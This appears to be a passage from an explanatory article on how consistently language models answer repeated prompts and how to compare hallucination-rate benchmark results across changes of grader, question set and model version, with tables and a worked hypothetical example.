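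If a model gets c of the six answers right, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers, and C(6, 4), the number of ways to choose four of all six answers, is 15. If five of the six answers are right, the model's accuracy on the prompt is 83%, but the chance that four answers chosen at random are all right is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure multiplies this chance across the four prompts in a family, so all 16 chosen answers must be right. The table gives averages for six of the 18 models, each at the highest effort level tested.

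| Model | Accuracy | Right at least once in four attempts | Right four times out of four | Right in all 16 attempts on a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
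| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on individual prompts. The share it solved at least once was 0.4 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time, compared with 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of Astra's errors were therefore on prompts it failed every time, so asking again would seldom have helped. Averaged over all the models, about half of the prompts that a model did not solve every time were ones it failed all six times, and it solved the rest at least once.

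Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it at least once in four attempts. This favours tasks that produce unstable answers, so the benchmark cannot measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The bias against any particular model is limited, because none of the panel's models are among the 18 in the final results and 16 of the 18 came out after the prompts were finished.

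A model's overall score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 3,000 questions correctly on each run. About half of its results would change between right and wrong from one run to the next, yet its total accuracy would typically vary by less than a percentage point. A single run is therefore enough for a leaderboard with thousands of questions, but a user can infer little from it about whether the answer to a particular question will be the same tomorrow.

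For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

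Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation connected with the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. They also sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations.

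Daily testing finds rare errors that a single test would usually miss. A chatbot with a 1% chance of answering a question wrongly each day would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in 70 days. A finding that a chatbot was wrong "at least once" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

Answers that alternate between right and wrong over time suggest randomness or changing search results, whereas a lasting change that starts on one date suggests an update. The facts may also change, making a previously correct answer wrong. Before attributing variation to changes over time, a tester could ask each question 20 times on the same day to see how much comes from randomness alone.

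### Comparing results over time

A tester who plans ahead can separate most of these effects:

1. Save every answer, along with the exact model version, effort level, instructions and fallback.
2. When the grader changes, grade the saved answers again with the new one. Any difference comes from the grader.
3. When the questions change, run a fixed set of models on both the old and new questions with the same grader. Open-weight models are best for this, because the tester can keep an unchanged copy.
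4. Test a new model only after measuring the other changes, and run it on the same questions and settings as the old one.

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a model had a hallucination rate of 40% in March and its updated version has a rate of 46% in November. Between the two tests, the tester changed both the grader and the questions. Each test has 1,000 questions.

| Answers | Questions | Grader | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
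|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, saved in March | Old | Old | 600 | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| The same saved answers | Old | New | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Old model, new run | New | New | 500 | 275 | 225 | 55% |
| Updated model | New | New | 550 | 207 | 243 | 46% |

On the same questions, the updated model gave 68 fewer wrong answers than the old model and 50 more correct ones. The published rate still rose by 6 points, because the new grader added 10 points and the new questions added 5, while the update removed 9. This rise would have led readers to think that the update had made the model worse.

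Some of these effects are more certain than others. The 10-point regrading effect is exact for this set of answers, because both gradings used the same answers. The 5-point question effect comes from two different sets of questions and has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the new questions may be no harder than the old ones. The 9-point improvement has a margin of about 6.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 3,000 questions in each set, these margins would be about 40% smaller.

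The new grader may also affect scores on the new questions differently than on the old ones, for instance if more of the new questions have answers that can be partly correct. A tester can check this by also grading the new answers with the old grader while it is still available. Artificial Analysis can no longer do this with its first grader, which Google deprecated. A tester could keep using an open-weight grader indefinitely.

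Sometimes the old version of the tested model is no longer available to run on the new questions. A fixed set of other models, run on both the old and new questions, can then give only an estimate of their effect. If the new questions raised the rates of five such models by between 2 and 8 points, the effect on the missing model was probably in that range. The tester should report the whole range, because a model that declines to answer unusually often, such as Gemini 4 Argon, may be affected very differently from the average.

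Artificial Analysis already follows part of this procedure. It changed AA-Omniscience's grader in August and its questions in October, so the two changes did not affect scores at the same time. It also plots models' net scores on both versions. If it published the same comparison for hallucination rates, along with the counts of all four grades, readers could trace cases such as Argon's.

People who reuse the figures can at least avoid mixing versions. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, part of an online gallery of language models, lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index in separate fields, with the dates he collected them. A model without a published 5.0 score gets "N/A" for that version, even if it has an older score. For a hallucination rate, a complete entry might read: "Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, 4% of questions without a correct answer, AA-Omniscience version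 1.1, graded by GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, December 2026".
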